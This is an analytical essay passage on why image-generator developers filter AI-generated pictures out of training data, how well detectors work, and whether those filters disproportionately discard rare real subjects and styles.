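Most developers say they remove generated images for the sake of visual quality. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's account of an earlier generator, explains that removing these images prevents the model from learning their "artifacts or biases".

| Source | How it removes generated images | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *Imagen 3* | Filtering during data cleaning | Artifacts and biases |
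| *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* | Detector, and whole sources | Distorted data, and training that converges badly |
| *Z-Image* | Detector, and no distillation from other models | Worse quality and realism, and a closed feedback loop |
| *LongCat-Image Technical Report* | Detector | "Plastic" or "greasy" textures, and early convergence |
| *LPM* | Removal from the training set | Overly smooth surfaces with too little random detail |
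| Lee and colleagues | Small classifiers | A biased output, and a limit on quality |

These explanations are less independent than they look. The Z-Image team cites Imagen 3 for its findings, but Google only states the purpose of its filtering and gives no measurements. Meituan's team says its experiments showed the damage, and Krea's team says it found the bias, but neither reports how many generated images caused the problem or how much worse the output became.

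Lee and colleagues argue that generated images are easier to learn. Smooth surfaces are easy to predict from their surroundings, so the network can quickly reduce its error on these images. Meituan's team similarly describes training on contaminated data as converging faster at first, then settling into a narrow solution that later fine-tuning can't improve much.

It is less obvious why a small share of generated images should affect all of a model's output. If 2% of the training pictures look plastic and the model reproduces their frequency, only about 2% of its output should look plastic. One possible explanation is that later filters raise the share of generated images, which are often polished and so may do well when developers select pictures for beauty. Suppose 2% of the pre-training set is generated, and the selection for the next stage keeps 5% of the real pictures but 30% of the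 generated ones. The next training set is then about 11% generated. Guidance could raise the share in the output further if the plastic pictures match their captions especially well. If later filters do concentrate generated images, developers have a good reason to tighten the detector's cut-off in later stages, as the Wan-Image team does.

Another finding from Meituan suggests that simple pictures in general cause the problem, not only generated ones. Too many illustrations, cartoons and anime pictures early in training made the model worse at realistic images, which the team calls a "collapse" of the realistic part of its output. The team therefore limited artistic pictures to about 0.5% of the pre-training data and raised them to 2.5% in the middle stage. This rule deliberately makes many styles rare in the data, whether people or AI made the pictures, and could affect a minor painting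 style more than a few generated images would.

The complaint also seems to conflict with the MONET experiment, in which a model trained on 75% generated images scored as well as one trained on photographs. Both could be right, because the experiment stopped after a fixed number of training steps, without fine-tuning the models for realism. If generated images speed up early learning but limit later improvement, a test that ends early would show only the benefit. FID may also miss a slight waxiness in skin that people notice at once. A developer could test this by training the same model with and without the filter, fine-tuning both versions, and asking people to compare the textures.

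Even a clear result from that test would be weak evidence about tail loss. A model could draw otterhounds as often as it should but give them all plastic fur, or it could draw perfect fur on other dogs and never produce an otterhound. Tencent's concern about distorted data and the Z-Image team's concern about uniform data are more relevant, since both could involve how often rare subjects appear, but neither team reports counting them.

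By the earlier estimate, a small share of generated images does little harm to rare subjects in a single round. But developers report seeing the texture problem in the first model they train on contaminated data, which is why they installed the filters without waiting for evidence that rare subjects were disappearing.

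## How accurate are the filters, and do they discard rare real images?

The best detectors catch 80% to 98% of generated images when they have trained on similar pictures. They catch far fewer from unfamiliar generators, and some wrongly flag most of the real pictures in a new collection. Filtering would cause tail loss if the wrongly flagged pictures were mainly of rare subjects or styles. A recent test on well-known painting styles found only small losses, but nobody has published a test on rare subjects.

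### How detectors work

Published detectors use three main kinds of evidence: fine patterns in the pixels, how closely a generator can reproduce the image, and the features that a large vision model extracts from it.

Most generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers, and the enlargement leaves regular patterns that a camera doesn't produce. A detector can bring out these patterns by subtracting from each pixel the average of the 3-by-3 block around it, which removes most of the scene and leaves the finest detail. It can also shrink the picture, enlarge it again and subtract the result from the original. A classifier then learns which of the remaining differences are typical of generated images.

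Reconstruction detectors add noise to an image, use a diffusion model to remove it, and measure how much the image has changed:

Δ(x) = |x − R(x)|

Here x is the image and R(x) is its reconstruction. A generated image is already the kind of picture the model produces, so reconstruction barely changes it, while a real photograph changes more. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* why this works less well as generators improve. The gap between real and generated images shrinks until the random error in the reconstruction hides it. They reconstruct the image twice and subtract the second error from the first, which cancels much of the randomness.

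Reconstruction-based detectors might be relatively safe for rare subjects. A model that can't draw an otterhound should reconstruct a photograph of one badly, and the large error would lead the detector to classify the photograph as real. A photograph of a foggy field, which any model can reproduce, is probably at more risk of being discarded.

The third method trains a simple classifier on the features of a large vision model, much as Krea does. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *SSAFE* with the vision model PE-Core and only 10,000 training images. On AIGIBench, an earlier benchmark, their classifier caught 80.1% of generated images and wrongly flagged 1.4% of real ones. Real and generated images separated clearly in models trained on images with text, such as SigLIP, but much less clearly in models trained on images alone, such as DINOv3. Krea names a model of each kind as a possible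 basis for its filters, so the choice could affect their accuracy.

Detectors often fail on new generators because they learn the traces of the generators in their training set and pass any image without those traces. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors on human paintings and images from two older generators. The detectors missed 0.3% to 7% of new images from those two generators, but 43% to 58% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which wasn't in the training set.

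### The newest benchmarks

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, and on 126,600 real images on similar topics from LAION-Aesthetics, a web collection selected for attractiveness. They removed the metadata and saved every image as a JPEG so that detectors couldn't tell the two groups apart by file format. This matters because *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that a metadata shortcut in a widely used benchmark had made detectors look more accurate than they are on ordinary web pictures.

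The team first ran 15 detectors as their developers had released them. Most were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and three caught at most 0.2% of the generated images. The team then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the benchmark's images and tested them on the rest and on DailyBench, another 2026 benchmark. The table shows results for two existing detectors, AIDE and LTD, and the team's own, MAFDNet. In each cell, the first number is the share of generated images caught, and the second is the share of real images wrongly flagged.

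| Detector | As released, on AIGI-26 | Retrained, on AIGI-26 | Retrained, on DailyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.1% / 0.7% | 88.2% / 13.9% | 83.9% / 79.3% |
| LTD | 3.7% / 3.7% | 97.8% / 23.6% | 94.0% / 90.1% |
| MAFDNet | Not applicable | 87.3% / 10.3% | 65.3% / 25.7% |

The released versions labeled almost everything real, whereas the retrained versions of AIDE and LTD labeled most of DailyBench generated, including most of its real pictures. They had probably learned what real pictures look like in one collection and flagged real pictures that looked different. This kind of mistake could remove rare subjects, though a company with billions of pictures can train on a much wider range of real ones than this team did.

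Park and Owens showed in Community Forensics, a 2024 collection of images from 4,803 generators, that detectors cope better with unfamiliar images when they are trained on more generators and more varied ones. Variety may matter more than number. Lee, Kim and colleagues grouped 28 generators by the similarity of their images and trained a detector on 8 representatives. It was 96.4% accurate on the team's own set of modern images, compared with 94.9% for a detector trained on the same number of images chosen at random.

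*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) studies how well detectors identify generated images after the usual processing on the web. A vision-language model described each real image, a language model turned the description into a prompt, and several of 42 generators made images from it. The real and generated halves of the dataset therefore show much the same subjects. In a harder subset, called Expert, the two halves match closely in content and quality. The researchers also altered copies of the test images with up to five successive processing steps, chosen from 35 kinds such as blur, added noise, watermarks and repeated compression.

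They scored the detectors by AUROC, the ranking measure that He and colleagues used for their X-ray classifiers. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One detector trained on REALIS scored 0.985 on clean images in the standard test set. On the processed Expert images, the best detector trained on REALIS scored 0.752, and the best conventional detector without that training scored 0.550. Much of the drop came from real pictures that the detectors now flagged as generated.

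The team also tested the trained detectors on clean images at their default threshold. The detectors wrongly flagged 16% of real pictures on average, with rates ranging from under 1% to 59%. Those that flagged few real pictures often missed many generated ones. One that flagged almost no real pictures caught only 12% of the generated images in the Expert set.

A detector's threshold can matter more than the choice of detector. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran 12 detectors, 11 published methods and their own variant of one of them, on real smartphone photographs from the web (9,115 for all but the slowest detector). They set each detector's threshold so that it misclassified real and generated images at equal rates on a calibration set. UnivFD, which uses a vision model's features, flagged 0.2% of the photographs as generated when calibrated on old GAN images and 39.1% when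 calibrated on modern generated images. With the modern calibration, the 12 detectors flagged between 17% and 91%.

Adjusting the threshold can still help an old detector. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) recovers some of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar generators this way. But no threshold will separate real images from generated ones if a detector gives both similar scores, as many detectors did on AIGI-26.

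### How much gets through

The share of generated images left after filtering depends on three numbers: the share g before filtering, the fraction c of generated images that the detector catches, and the fraction f of real images that it wrongly flags. The remaining share is

g(1 − c) / [g(1 − c) + (1 − g)(1 − f)]

Suppose a detector catches 95% of generated images and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. In a crawl that is 10% generated, it leaves 5 generated and 882 real images out of every 1,000, so the generated share falls to 0.6%. In a library that is 48% generated, as Adobe Stock was in 2025, the same detector reduces the share to 4.5%. The other rows of the table use measured rates.

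| Rates used | Generated images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Share left from a 10% crawl | Share left from a 48% library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 95% | 2% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues, on AIGIBench | 80.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 15.7% |
| MAFDNet, on AIGI-26 | 87.3% | 10.3% | 1.5% | 11.6% |
| MAFDNet, on DailyBench | 65.3% | 25.7% | 4.9% | 30.1% |
| Average of detectors trained on REALIS, on the Expert set | 44.7% | 16% | 6.8% | 37.8% |

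A company that keeps adding new generators to its training data may get better results than the lower rows show. The Expert set is also harder than an ordinary crawl, because a crawl contains many older and cruder generated images. But web pictures have often been compressed and resized, and the rates in the table come from images without the processing that REALIS added.

Real images wrongly flagged as generated hardly affect the share of generated images left after filtering, but they can make up much of what the developer discards. When the illustrative detector filters the crawl with 10% generated images, 16% of the discarded images are real. With MAFDNet's rates on AIGI-26, just over half of the discarded images are real.

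Developers can avoid this by removing only the pictures that the detector is most confident about, as one Alibaba team does in pre-training. But with an outdated detector, this removes very few generated pictures. When von Stryk and Keuper let each of 12 detectors flag only 1% of the real pictures in a 2026 test set, none caught more than 3.8% of the generated ones. At that rate, a filter would reduce the share of generated pictures in a dataset from 10% to 9.7%.

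### Which real pictures do filters remove?

A filter causes tail loss if it discards real pictures of a rare subject more often than other real pictures. Suppose it wrongly discards 30% of the pictures in a minor painting style and 2% of real pictures overall. The style's share of the remaining real pictures would then be 0.70/0.98, or 71% of what it was. Running the same filter again would remove no more real pictures, but a second filter that makes different mistakes would.

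A filter that discards rare real images can easily be worse than no filter. Suppose that 10% of a crawl is generated and that generators produce otterhounds at 0.8 times their real frequency. Without a filter, otterhounds have 98% of their proper share of the crawl. Now suppose a filter removes every generated image but also flags 2% of real ones. If it flags 4% of real otterhounds, their share is about the same as without the filter, and if it flags more, their share is lower. If 48% of the images are generated, the break-even point is about 11%, so a filter can flag more real otterhounds without reducing their share when there are more generated images to remove. This calculation covers only how often the breed appears. Removing badly drawn otterhounds might be worth losing a few photographs.

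The best evidence about styles comes from Thakur and colleagues, who tested five detectors on ten kinds of painting, from Baroque to ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints). The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.2% and 8.2% of human paintings as AI-generated. The study's accuracy figures for each style imply that the average detector flagged about 1.7% of Realist paintings, 1.0% of ukiyo-e, and no more than about 16% of any style.

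But the test favoured human art, because the paintings came from the same collection as the training data, which held equal numbers of each style, and all ten styles are well known. An older study, *Organic or Diffused* (2024), suggests that a detector could do much worse on a style it has never seen. It used 280 works by living artists in seven styles. One commercial detector, Hive, flagged none of them as AI-generated, while two others flagged 24.5% and 67.4%. Style made no notable difference, so the gaps came mainly from the detectors. A research detector trained on images of everyday scenes was 92% accurate on such images but only 50% accurate on art.

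Filters are probably less accurate on anime. *AniPrO* (2026) explains that human artists deliberately use flat colours, simplified lines and exaggerated anatomy, so oddities that would show a photograph was generated may just be part of a drawing's style.

Several studies have found differences between kinds of photographs:

- **Polished pictures.** Gushchin and colleagues sorted images by a score for attractiveness. On average, 16 detectors wrongly flagged 16.0% of real pictures in the most attractive fifth and 8.8% in the least attractive fifth.
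- **Simple pictures.** The same detectors flagged 12.2% of real pictures with at most one recognisable object and 9.2% of those with seven or more.
- **Retouched faces.** Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, found that slight skin smoothing raised one detector's false alarms from 21.7% to 33.3%, and heavy brightening raised them to 35.0%. Some other kinds of retouching had no such effect. *Deceptive Beauty* (2025) also found more errors as beauty filters grew stronger.
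- **Dark pictures.** AIDE flagged smartphone photographs taken in very low light 24.6 percentage points more often, according to von Stryk and Keuper. Ten of their 12 detectors varied by less than 8 points with lighting.
- **Compressed pictures.** *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five detectors and tested them on 2,000 images. The 106 images that the combination got wrong, 66 of them real, were more heavily compressed than the rest.

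The first result is awkward for developers because the filter removes more of the attractive pictures they select for in later training stages. A photo of a single otterhound posed on a lawn might be both polished and simple. Compression could also affect rare subjects if many pictures of them are small files on old forums, though nobody has checked this.

Detectors may also wrongly flag older photographs. Von Stryk and Keuper found that four of their detectors flagged pictures from phones without neural-network processing more often than pictures from phones that rely heavily on it. The gap was 39 percentage points for AIDE and 49 for another detector. Researchers had worried about the opposite, that detectors would mistake modern phone pictures for generated ones because of this processing. Von Stryk and Keuper suggest that the detectors mistake the natural noise of older cameras for a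 sign of generation. Almost none of the phones dated from after 2020, so the worry about the newest ones remains untested. A developer who uses old photographs because they are certain to be real would do more harm than good by running such a detector over them.

Accuracy could also depend on which groups of people are in a picture. *AI-Face* (2024) compares 12 detectors of AI-generated faces by gender, age and skin tone. Its measures include equal odds, which requires a detector to make each kind of error equally often for every group. It covers only faces, so it can't show whether a filter removes more pictures of, say, a small community's festivals or clothing.

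These studies give no rates for computer renders, scans of old prints or medical images. The benchmarks tend to leave out unusual pictures. Gushchin and colleagues kept only 22% of their 13 million candidate pictures, dropping collages, cluttered scenes and pictures dominated by text. Von Stryk and Keuper removed illustrations and scanned documents to keep only photographs. Both choices make sense for a fair comparison of detectors, but the published rates therefore apply to fairly ordinary pictures and may be too low for rare ones.

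Having people check the flagged pictures might not solve the problem. Thakur and colleagues describe earlier research in which expert artists were better than other people at spotting generated art but tended to label unusual or abstract human works as generated. Reviewers like these would restore many conventional paintings that the filter had wrongly flagged, but would still discard some of the rarest human works.

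### Edited and partly generated pictures

Many pictures are partly real and partly generated, so neither label of a two-label detector fits them. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) proposes four classes: pictures straight from a camera, photographs that a generative tool has restyled, photographs with altered content in one area, and fully generated images. Lee, Kim and colleagues exclude edited pictures from their definition of a generated image, while von Stryk and Keuper count any camera picture of a physical scene as real, however much the phone has processed it. Two filters can therefore treat the same picture differently even if both work as intended.

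Detectors often miss edits. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested 24 detector configurations on pictures that had circulated online. One was a real photograph of a Mumbai flyover to which somebody had added a bus, and 20 of the 24 classified it as real. 22 made the same mistake with a photograph in which clothing had been edited.

Other edits can get a whole photograph flagged. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) started with 30,000 real pictures and used generative tools to repaint part of each one, typically about 4% of its area. It then made a third version of each by exchanging pixels between the original and the edited copy, and found that the detectors relied on traces spread across the whole picture, not on the repainted part. If a photographer erases a passer-by, the outcome may therefore depend on the software. A tool that reprocesses the entire file could leave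 traces everywhere, while one that changes only the patch might leave nothing the detector recognises.

What the tool generated matters more for training than how much of the picture it covers. A model still learns what an otterhound looks like from a real photograph of one with a generated strip of grass. If the meadow is real and the otterhound is generated, the model learns how another generator depicts the breed, even if the dog fills only 4% of the frame. Adobe's labelling rule, which depends on whether the contributor changed the main subject, reflects this distinction better than a detector that gives one score for the whole picture.

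### What a test for rare subjects would need

No public benchmark tests a company's private filter on the company's own pictures. The closest evidence comes from the MOSS-Image team, whose detector flagged at most 1.4% of 7.9 million Flickr photographs that are old enough to be real. Even a rate that low could hide the loss of a rare subject. If one in 10,000 of these photographs showed an otterhound, removing all 790 or so would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

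A developer could easily check whether a filter discards too many real images of a rare subject, such as otterhounds, by running it on 100 photographs of them from a collection older than image generators. The filter should flag about two if it treats otterhounds like other pictures, but might flag 30 if it has a serious problem with the breed. That difference is large enough to detect with 100 pictures, whereas measuring how often a generator draws the breed takes a million images. Choosing which subjects to check is harder, though lists such as Krea's 5 million names from Wikipedia would be a start. None of the teams that describe their filters has published such a count.
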